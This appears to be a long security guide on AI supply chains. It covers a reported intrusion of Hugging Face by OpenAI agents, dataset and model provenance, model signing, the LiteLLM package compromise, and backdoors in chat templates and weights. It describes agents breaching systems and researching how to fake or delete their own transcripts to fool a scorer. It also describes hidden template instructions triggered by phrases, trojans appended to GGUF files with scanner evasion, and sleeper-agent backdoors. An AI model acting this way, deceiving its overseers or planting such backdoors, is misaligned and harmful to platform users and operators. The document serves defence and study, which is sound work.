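Much of this account rests on logs from a computer that Hugging Face didn't own. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left a code-running service open to the internet, and the agents used it as their base. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the list of actions from these logs, then matched actions to its own records from the dataset workers and the platform's API.

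The company's summary doesn't give the share of actions that both sets of logs confirm, but the dates allow a rough estimate. About 4,900 of the actions fall on 9 and 10 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July, so Hugging Face's own logs would contain little of this activity. The other 12,700 actions fall in the period when platform records could confirm at least some of them. Without the outside logs, the company would probably still have known that its workers had leaked files and run commands, and where someone had used the stolen credentials, but it would have known far less about the order and purpose of events.

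The figure of 17,600 is also a minimum. The company referred to the "full attacker action log" in its first report, but said in the second that it had retrieved only some of the agents' logs. Anything in the missing logs is on record only if another system captured it.

An intruder's own log may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed the benchmark's scorer would inspect those transcripts. That finding concerned records at OpenAI and doesn't mean the logs Hugging Face recovered were false, but it is a good reason to give more weight to logged actions that also appear in the platform's records.

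Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence which model was behind the attack. OpenAI made the attribution after noticing suspicious activity on 19 July. It linked the activity to the intrusion the next day and announced this on 21 July. OpenAI had the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike check its main findings. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts agree on the main events, which supports both accounts because each company had records that the other lacked.

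More evidence was publicly available. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes over 80,000 pieces of attack code that outside investigators reassembled from chains of shortened web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and said it already had copies, but it hadn't known about this set of links. The links had been public for more than two months and contained some of its access keys, which it had revoked in July. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, separately analyses more than 500 items that the agents had left in public repositories.

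### Reading the logs with AI

Hugging Face's staff also used AI to detect and investigate the attack. A language model was already sorting their security alerts, and it exposed the intrusion by connecting them. But according to noze's account of the second report, the system had given the alerts too low a priority, so nobody fully understood the attack while it was under way. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

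To investigate, the staff used AI agents to analyze the action log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Nobody could realistically have sorted 17,600 actions by hand in the time available, but a model can misread a log, so the agents' findings need checking against the original entries.

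Decoding was the most valuable part of the investigation because the attacking agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Without decoding, they could have failed to cancel three-quarters of those credentials.

The first models the investigators tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Fortune). An investigator has to submit real attack commands and ask what they do. An attacker might send exactly the same request, and the providers' safety filters couldn't tell the two apart.

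Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the logs, which were full of credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. Another option is to arrange special access with a provider in advance, because a company under attack can't wait for an application to go through. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

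### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

Hugging Face wrote in its first report that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". How much this should reassure users depends on what the investigators were able to check. The next table combines the first report with the details noze summarises from the second.

| Part of the platform | Finding | Basis |
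|---|---|---|
| Published packages and container images (software bundled ready to run) | Unchanged | Digests matched the expected values |
| Source code | No unauthorised changes, although the agents had gained write access | Review of the code's history and its automated workflows |
| Dataset server's internal database | Agents read it but didn't write to it or copy it in bulk | Network records, for the copying |
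| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | The first report describes no specific check |

The result for packages and images is the strongest, provided the company kept the expected digests where the agents couldn't change them. These checks detect changes to files but can't show that someone read them, so a clean result for source code is compatible with the theft of four private repositories.

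Tampering is hardest to rule out in public content. The agents had found 14 users' credentials exposed on the internet, and OpenAI confirms that these credentials allowed writing to the platform. An edit made with one of them would appear in the site's history as the owner's work. There is no sign that the agents altered anyone's model this way. To prove that they didn't, the company would need digests of every public file from before 9 July, stored out of the agents' reach, and an explanation for each later change. A user who recorded the digest of a downloaded model in June can check that one file by downloading it again and comparing the digests.

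The company also changed its wording as the investigation went on. Its second report originally said that the five datasets held the benchmark's solutions, according to skybrian's copy in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The later version, which Schneier quotes, says only that there were "five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. The second report also states that the rest of the customer content was unaffected, a firmer claim than the first report made.

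### An ordinary flaw in an AI pipeline

Some security writers, including trackr.live in *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, think the AI agents have distracted people from a familiar kind of flaw. RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer. Hugging Face partly agrees. It lists unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the causes, and accepts that a capable human could have exploited them. Elastic, a security software company, calls the route through Hugging Face conventional and argues that existing detection rules cover much of it. Elastic sells those rules, but its description of the route is consistent with Hugging Face's.

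Any service that converts strangers' documents or images takes a risk similar to that of processing datasets, so Hugging Face's first report also went too far in arguing that data processing leaves AI platforms "uniquely exposed". But the consequences can be worse in an AI pipeline. A hijacked dataset worker can change what a model learns, which is much harder to trace and undo than the bad document a hijacked converter may produce, which someone can delete. The agents in July were after a benchmark, but someone who wanted to poison a model could use the same foothold.

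The conventional view is the better guide to repairs, since closing the loader flaws and removing the credentials would have stopped this intrusion whether a person or a model was behind it. The use of AI agents mattered more to the attack's scale. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the agents could keep trying because each attempt took so little effort. Companies that have relied on attackers giving up on minor weaknesses now have less time to fix them.

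### A safe way to load a dataset

Suppose the data company's next export reaches the insurer as HDF5 files with a configuration file and a loading script. Engineers first store the files unopened and record their digests in the manifest. They then set the loading software to refuse scripts, templates and references to outside files. Each of these three needs its own setting or check, because a ban on remote code would not have stopped the Hugging Face worker from disclosing its files. Checks on references must cover local files as well as web addresses, because Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses blocked some early attempts, as Elastic notes, and the agents turned to local files instead.

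The easiest solution is often to ask the seller for a plain format such as CSV. If the data can't be read without a loading script, an engineer should review the script, save that exact version and run only the saved copy. The review may miss something, so the script still needs to run in isolation.

The insurer should open the export on a new worker that handles this one dataset and is then deleted. A separate virtual machine is safer than a container on a shared machine, because the intruders at Hugging Face got from a container to the machine running it. Starting a machine for every dataset would be expensive for a hub with constant uploads, but not for an insurer that buys a few exports a year.

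This worker should hold no standing credentials, meaning passwords or keys that stay valid after the job ends. A service outside the worker can copy the export in and collect the result. If the worker has to fetch the file itself, it should get a credential that works only for that file and expires within minutes. Engineers should also block the worker's access to the cloud's metadata service, an internal address from which programs can obtain the machine's credentials. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked its workloads' access to this service only after the attack. Rapid7, another security company, gives similar advice on credentials and also recommends isolating each worker from the systems around it.

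Converting a file of claims requires no internet access, so the worker should have none. Blocking only suspicious sites would not be enough, because the agents in July sent their commands through paste sites, public datasets and other ordinary services with good reputations. Even with no network access, the worker can leak secrets through its output. The agents read stolen credentials in the output of Hugging Face's own dataset service. Keeping secrets off the worker therefore matters more than cutting its network connection.

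The worker should send its logs to storage that it can't edit. An import job has little reason to start a command shell, search for passwords or contact an unfamiliar address, and Elastic recommends alerts for all three. Elastic also recommends monitoring the cluster and cloud audit logs for signs of stolen credentials, since an intruder may use them from another computer.

Finally, a service outside the worker should write and sign the lineage record. It computes digests of the export before the worker receives it and of the result afterwards, and adds the versions of the loader and the worker's software. The worker must never be able to read the signing key, because an intruder who obtained it could sign a false history for a dataset. At Hugging Face, according to noze, the agents found a key among a cluster's secrets and used it to produce valid identity tokens.

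The signature proves which job produced the result, but a hostile file could still have corrupted the conversion. For an important dataset, the insurer can convert the export a second time with unrelated software on another isolated worker. If both runs produce the same claims with the same decisions, a hostile file could have corrupted the result only by causing the same errors in both programs.

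## Verifying who produced a model and whether it has changed

Clean training data doesn't help if someone swaps the model trained on it. After each download, fine-tuning run or move to new storage, the insurer's engineers need to know that they still have the right files. They can check a single file with a digest, but a model is usually a folder of files that can total more than 100 gigabytes.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a standard for signing a model's whole folder at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works with any model format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the same standard and explains the reasons for its design.

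### How model signing works

Suppose the insurer's fine-tuned model has four files. A signing program computes the digest of each one and lists the results in a manifest, shown here with invented digests cut to four characters:

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 9c41… |
| config.json | Settings for the model's structure | 07be… |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for cutting text into units | e2d8… |
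| chat_template.jinja | Chat template | 51fa… |

Hashing is the slowest step because the program must read every byte. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, part of the documentation for the standard's free signing tool, describes an option to split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel.

As with a dataset, the program then signs the manifest. CoSAI advises against signing each file separately, because a buyer might end up with files from different versions, such as new weights and an old tokenizer, each with a valid signature.

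The signed manifest goes into a separate file called a bundle, along with the certificate or other material a verifier needs. Signing does not change the model's files.

To verify the model, the insurer's server checks the signature on the manifest, computes digests of the files on its own disk and compares them with those listed in the manifest. Any difference makes the check fail. The server must also know whose signature to expect, and Sigstore's *model_signing* explains that the tool has no default for this. An intruder who replaced the model could sign the replacement with a different key, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The insurer therefore has to get the publisher's identity or public key from outside the folder it is checking.

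### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher can sign models with a private key that it keeps for years. This is simple and works without an internet connection, but anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher until somebody notices the theft.

The alternative, often called keyless signing and described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, uses a key for only one signature. An engineer or a training job proves its identity to a login provider, such as Google or GitHub. A certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the temporary key to that identity. The program signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list whose entries can't be changed or deleted. The bundle includes proof that the entry is in the log, so a buyer can verify the model long after the certificate has expired.

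Someone who stole an engineer's login could still sign a model in the insurer's name. But signing would add an entry to the public log, and the insurer could find it by searching for its own identity. The log offers little protection if nobody checks it, and Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor it for such entries.

Competitors can also use a public log to see when a company signs models and under which identities. The signing tool supports private logs, but outsiders then lose an independent record of what the company signed.

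### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge on the site, and users can verify the signatures themselves. IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's hub for data and models, that automatically signed each model with the uploader's account identity.

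All three companies helped to develop the standard, so their use of it is little evidence of how widely other publishers have adopted it. Information about where models come from is also sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found a named base model for 29.6% of them and a named training dataset for only 7.1%. These names are usually just labels that the uploader typed in.

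The software is also young. Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing tool's change log, lists a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1, that made the command-line program report success even when verification had failed. An automated pipeline that relied on the earlier version would have accepted an altered model, so it is worth regularly testing that the checker rejects a deliberately damaged one.

### Three changes to the insurer's model

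If an intruder replaces model.safetensors in storage, as IBM's team did on SageMaker, the registry entry looks the same, but verification fails because the new file's digest doesn't match the 9c41… in the manifest. The intruder can't change the manifest to match without signing it again, which requires the insurer's key or login.

In a second attack, the intruder edits the chat template but not the weights. Verification fails if the manifest lists the template, as it does here. But a signer can exclude files from the manifest. This option is meant for files that don't affect the model's behaviour, and by default it covers only the housekeeping files of Git, a version-control system. If an engineer excludes the template by mistake, the bundle records the exclusion, and the tool can then skip the template during verification, which lets the altered version pass.

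An intruder can also avoid the check by adding a template as a new file if the tool is set to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. Normally, the tool rejects such files. The tool also doesn't examine a template that the serving application keeps in its own settings, outside the model folder. The insurer should therefore compare the manifest with the list of files that the server loads.

The third change happens before signing, when the insurer trains on the dishonest employee's falsified claims. The training job signs the finished model, so verification passes, as it did for the falsified dataset. Google (2025) argues that signing could prevent most of the compromises it identifies in making and distributing a model, but signing does not protect against this change.

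### Claims about origin and behaviour

CoSAI divides signed statements about models into integrity claims, provenance claims and generic property claims. An integrity claim gives a model's digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, such as the insurer's training job, the base model and the data snapshot. A generic property claim can cover almost anything else, such as the model's score on a test of 2,000 past insurance claims.

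Each claim names the person or system making it. The buyer decides which of these identities to trust and for what. If a claim proves false, the buyer can stop trusting that identity and look up everything else it signed.

The insurer needs all three kinds. A provenance claim lets staff trace a bad dataset to the model, whereas an accurate test score might not reveal the problem if the 2,000 insurance claims included few floods.

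CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. A second signature at publication can show that the company meant to release that version.

### How Atlas records a training run

Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues' design for signed records of data and models, generates provenance claims during training rather than relying on an engineer to type them by hand and possibly get them wrong.

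If the insurer used Atlas, a small program running alongside the training job would compute digests of the dataset, base model, training code and settings as they entered the job. The job's trusted execution environment would add measurements of the machine's firmware and software. When training ended, the program would compute the digest of the new weights, put everything in one record and sign it with a key created inside the trusted execution environment.

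Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can follow the chain from the claims assistant back to the original export. At each step, the auditor checks that the expected party signed the record, that the files match their known digests and that the recorded process was approved.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. These figures are promising, but they don't show how much overhead Atlas would add for a large model trained across many machines.

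Large models also train mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and the team found hardware support for attestation lacking on them. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to systems that combine GPUs with ordinary processors. Atlas doesn't defend against physical attacks on the hardware either. *PAL\*M* cites researchers who broke trusted execution environments by tapping a computer's memory connections.

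A hostile dataset can still hijack an approved program, as the seller's file could do to the insurer's import script. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built EVOLVE to address this. The system monitors what the program writes and the order in which its instructions run, then ties the result to digests of the inputs and outputs. With EVOLVE, requests took on average from 1.07 times as long for decision trees to 2.13 times as long for a simple kind of neural network. The insurer might accept a doubling of time for a short import job but not for weeks of training.

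### How a verified model can change before use

A correct check applies only to the files the program read, at the moment it read them, so the insurer's server may still load something else.

The simplest cause is a name that can point to different files over time. Code that requests a model by name usually gets the latest version, so the server could load files that changed after someone verified the model. Tags such as "stable" have the same problem because the owner can move them to another version. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises requesting an exact commit, a fixed version identified by a long string of characters. For important systems, it also recommends that companies copy the model to storage they control.

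Unit 42 reported in 2025 that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model under the old address. If the owner had first transferred the model to another account, the old address redirected to the new one, so users had no reason to update their code. Anyone who then registered the old name would break the redirect, and the same code would fetch their model instead.

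Researchers found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one name from each catalogue, uploaded a test model and gained access to the computing environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names available to register again. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have left and blocks those models from being deployed on Vertex AI.

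Pinning to a commit protects against this because the new owner's model won't contain the old commit. A signature also protects against it if the signer's identity doesn't depend on the reused name. If a hub signed models with account names, as the Kaggle prototype did with account identities, it would need to ensure that a new owner could never inherit an old owner's identity.

A model's signature also stops applying when someone makes a legitimate change. Quantizing the insurer's model or merging an adapter into its weights produces new files that the old manifest doesn't cover. The engineer who made the change should sign the result and record the digests of the inputs and the tool's version and settings. If a quantized model comes from an unknown converter, the original maker's signature helps only if the insurer can repeat the conversion. It is often easier to download the signed original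 and quantize it in-house.

A model can also be swapped during upload or storage. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. Under certain conditions, the software placed the files in a storage bucket that an outsider controlled. In a test, the researchers replaced a model during the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it. Verifying the model before upload would not have detected this swap. Google completed its fixes on 15 April 2026.

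The remedy is to verify the model again immediately before loading it, as CoSAI recommends. Companies may be tempted to skip this because it takes time. One Llama model in NVIDIA's catalogue is 131 GB, so a server that reads 1 GB a second needs over two minutes to compute the model's digests. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes running the checks on GPUs and connects its software to Atlas, so that large models can be checked at every stage.

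Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, has an add-on that automates the check. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the add-on verifies the model before the application starts and blocks the application if verification fails. The project described the add-on as an early version. It checks only applications that carry a certain label when they are created, so anyone who can omit the label can avoid the check. The insurer would need a separate rule that rejects unlabelled applications, and it should make the model's storage read-only so that nobody can swap files after the check.

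### The LiteLLM compromise and the need for a record of each job

A verified model still runs on third-party software. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Both contained code that stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

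*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of the cause. LiteLLM's automated build system used the security scanner Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. A compromised copy of Trivy apparently ran in that system and read the project's publishing credentials, which every build step could reach. The attackers then uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, notes that LiteLLM's public code repository had no matching release. Reviewing the source code there would therefore not have revealed the attack.

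FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug made the malicious code launch copies of itself until an engineer's machine crashed. The package had arrived as a dependency of a code editor plugin.

Suppose the insurer had started a training job at 11:00 UTC that day, with a setup file that listed LiteLLM without a version number. The job could have installed 1.82.8. A rerun the next day would have installed a safe version from the same setup file. The insurer would need a record of what each job installed to know which models to distrust. If an affected job could write to the model registry, the stolen credentials could also have let an intruder replace other models.

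Even the time of the attack is uncertain, which makes it risky to rely on a job's start time alone:

| Account | Time before PyPI blocked the packages | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI says the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which would be around noon, but FutureSearch says PyPI had already blocked the packages at 11:25. PyPI should have the best records of its own actions. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, and the insurer would be wise to search that whole period.

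According to FutureSearch's analysis, version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code during installation, while 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded one particular component. Datadog Security Labs still advises treating an installation of either version as a full exposure of credentials. That is the safer rule, because replacing a password unnecessarily does much less harm than keeping a stolen one.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whichever version was latest. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the bad versions. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies to known versions and was unaffected.

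A lock file gives any project similar protection. It lists the exact version and digest of every package, including those that other packages bring in. A list of version numbers alone is weaker because it doesn't let anyone check that the files are the expected ones. PyPI also suggests refusing package versions released within the past few days, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. A three-day delay would have kept out both bad versions of LiteLLM.

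The lock file lists what a job should install, but the insurer also needs proof of what the job actually installed. LiteLLM published scripts that search build job logs for the two version numbers, but these work only if the logs still exist. A malicious package could also alter any package list that the job itself writes. A more reliable method is to install the packages in advance on a separate build machine, save the result as a container image, and record the image's digest and package list. Each training job then runs from a recorded image and installs nothing new, and a service outside the job writes the image's digest into the model's record.

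### A deployment gate

A deployment gate is a set of checks that a model must pass before it can run. For the insurer, the checks might be spread out like this:

| When | What to check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before download | The publisher's expected identity and the exact version | Find out who controls the account |
| After download | The signature, and whether the manifest covers every file the server will load | Isolate the files and contact the publisher |
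| After fine-tuning, merging or quantizing | Digests of the inputs and outputs, code version, settings and container image | Repeat the job from verified inputs |
| Before approval | Whether the test and inspection results refer to this model's digest | Test this exact version |
| At every load | The insurer's own signature and the approved digest | Refuse to start and keep the last approved version running |

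CoSAI suggests writing such rules into a deployment policy that software can enforce. The policy can also exclude file formats that may run code when opened. The team that approves models should control the policy. The training job should not have permission to change it, because an intruder might take over the job.

The verification tool needs the same care as any other dependency. NVIDIA recommends checking the digest of the signing package when installing it, because an altered verifier could approve any model.

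Many upstream models will be unsigned, and rejecting them all would probably leave the insurer with few to choose from. CoSAI expects companies to need a fallback that keeps whatever verification is possible. The insurer could download a specific commit, copy it to its own storage and record the digest of every file. If the maker publishes digests on a separate site, staff can compare them with the recorded ones. A second download from another network would help detect tampering along one route, although both copies would match if someone had altered the files on the hub itself.

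The insurer can then sign the copy with its own identity, attesting only that it received these files from a certain address on a certain date. The signature lets staff detect later changes to the model but doesn't verify who made it. The insurer's policy should require the label "origin unverified" on the model and every model derived from it. Until staff have inspected and tested such a model, they could use it to draft claim decisions for a person to review but give it no access to the payment tool.

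## Inspecting a model for hidden code and planted behaviour

The insurer may know exactly which files it has and who signed them without knowing what they do. Code bundled with a model can run as soon as a program loads the model, a chat template can insert extra instructions into a prompt, and the weights can contain a backdoor learned in training. Engineers can find the code and the template instructions by reading them, since both are text. They can't read a backdoor in the weights, so they have to search for it with statistics and experiments, which give much less certain answers.

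### What each file format permits

Many older models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call almost any function on the computer, so loading the file can run an attacker's program. The Next Web (2026) reports that researchers have documented models that gave attackers direct access to the machine of anyone who loaded them. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has blocked the usual form of this attack by default since version 2.6.

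Safetensors is a newer format that holds only arrays of numbers (tensors) and a header listing them. Loading a safetensors file runs no code from it. The loader also rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, on the website of the security tool Malspark.

A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a list of the tensors, and the weights. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so someone can add data after the weights without changing how the model behaves.

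| Format | Can loading run code from the file? | Where is the chat template? | Can the file carry data after the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | In a separate file | Yes |
| Safetensors | No | In a separate file | No |
| GGUF | Only through a flaw in the software that reads it | Inside the file | Yes |

A Python library for GGUF models had a flaw, discovered in 2024, that let chat templates run commands on the computer running the library, because it processed the templates without restrictions.

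### Code bundled with a model

The safetensors format protects only the weights. A model repository, the folder a publisher uploads to a hub, usually also contains configuration and tokenizer files, and sometimes Python scripts.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 JFrog, a software security company, found a repository that exploited these other files. A new Hugging Face account had published what looked like a small fine-tuned Llama model. Its configuration file specified that the model's code was in Python scripts in the same repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such scripts if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting. These scripts collected passwords and keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. The attacker had also put the same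 program in two pickle files and tried to run commands through the chat template.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built the model and then tested it on itself. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published its API key and database password.

Five hours later the account, now under a different name, uploaded a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A scanner for dangerous pickle files has nothing to examine in such a repository, but the scripts would have run before the library tried to read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog's earlier *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* analysed another malicious model on the hub.

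Leaving trust_remote_code off would have blocked the scripts, but this setting has failed before. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a flaw that let a model run code on users' computers even when the setting was off. Changing one field in the configuration file was enough, according to Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*. Researchers at HiddenLayer also got code to run by making small changes to a tokenizer file, longform.social reports. The insurer should keep its loading software up to date and still load any new model for the first time on an isolated worker without credentials, as it does with a dataset.

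### Chat templates that add instructions

A chat template can do harm without running any commands on the computer. It can check each user message for a certain phrase and, if the phrase appears, add an instruction above the application's standing instructions. The user never sees the added text, and the model generally treats it as coming from whoever runs the system.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The team changed only the templates. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. The team asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the clean or the altered template and with or without the phrase.

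Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and no trigger, and fell to 15% when the altered template was combined with the trigger phrase. Using the phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to be a doctor, but his father had actually wanted him to be a priest.

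A second hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address in answers. The models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in an invisible comment and 67% when it was encoded. Without the trigger, no model produced the address. The team repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). The success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average, so switching engines offers no protection.

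The results for agents are closer to the situation of the insurer, whose claims assistant can make payments. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the altered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. The figure for Qwen3-8B was only 19%, but Fogel and colleagues say this does not show that the model is safer. In most of the runs where the attack failed, its reasoning either covered only the user's task or used up the space for its answer before finishing.

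Defences against injected instructions had little effect, because they examine text from users, documents or tools, and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On another benchmark, one defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed every legitimate task.

The team also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and the hub's completed scan of one raised no flags. The scan checked for known malware, dangerous pickle files, suspicious model formats and vulnerable program code, none of which covers an ordinary template containing an instruction in English. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither had committed to fixing it by publication.

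A better check is to compare the template line by line with the one the model's maker published. The malicious addition in the experiments was under ten lines long, but it would stand out in a comparison. This check can raise false alarms, because many companies change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules. An automated scanner could look more specifically for a template that tests the user's message for a fixed phrase and then inserts an instruction. An attacker could disguise this pattern, so it is safer to have someone read every difference.

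Having people read every template is realistic because templates repeat so often. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, a hub's reviewers could read them all in about 520 hours and then check only new ones. The insurer could more simply discard the template that came with a repackaged model and use the maker's original.

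### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Template attacks have since appeared in publicly available models. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had a combined 2,428 downloads by the next day.

Two attackers were behind the five models. One, whom Düzgün calls timdedid, used a trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared in a user's message, the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to run commands.

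The other attacker, Mir2k, published two models whose files contained a remote access trojan after the weights. The trojan, which lets an outsider control a Windows computer, did nothing there because the software that runs the model never reads that part of the file. Days later, on 26 November, Mir2k changed both models' templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

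Mir2k also hid the program from virus scanners. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. A more reliable check is to compare the file's size with the end position of the weights given in the header. If the weights end at byte 4,000,000,000 and the file is 4,000,700,000 bytes long, the extra 700,000 bytes need to be explained. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, finds such data without running the model and can build a clean copy with the same weights. The insurer would then need to sign that copy.

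Pinning a model to a fixed version would have given users only partial protection against Mir2k. Someone who pinned it before 26 November would have kept the old template and never seen the command. But that version already contained the trojan, which would have stayed on the disk while every later digest check passed. Someone who first downloaded the model on 27 November would have pinned the dangerous template. The template change altered the file's digest, so a user who compared the two versions would have had a reason to investigate.

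Hugging Face's figure of 2,428 counts downloads, not victims, despite the title of Düzgün's article. One person or automated system can download a model many times. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the change got a template that didn't yet show the command. Even after the change, the attack worked only if someone ran the command on a Windows computer.

Five models in 3.27 million understates the rate among repositories with GGUF files, because most repositories have none. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 with GGUF files in April, which would make the rate roughly one in 36,000. That figure still includes only models that were online on the day of the scan and contained something it could recognise. It excludes the repositories in the JFrog case, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. The scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data, so it would also have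 missed a backdoor in the weights.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic drew wide attention to the problem with "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when their input contained a certain marker. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), several kinds of later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A backdoor can also originate in the earliest stage of training, as Hu and colleagues found with their agents.

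The insurer's test on 2,000 past claims would probably not reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one claim in 100,000, the test has about a 2% chance of including it (1 − 0.99999^2,000). If the attacker made up the phrase, no past claim will contain it. Trying to guess the phrase doesn't help either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences.

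General benchmarks are no better at revealing backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average scores on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of clean models that were otherwise trained the same way. Scores on the one that tests truthfulness sometimes moved by up to 10 points, but the direction depended on the type of backdoor, and the insurer would need a matching clean model to notice any change.

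Testers can also miss planted behaviour if they check only the model's text. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent to make an extra tool call that leaked data when the system date was in 2026. The visible answer was the same with or without the call. A test of the insurer's assistant should therefore record every tool call as well as the text, and run the same claims with different dates, customer names and standing instructions.

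### Changes after a clean test

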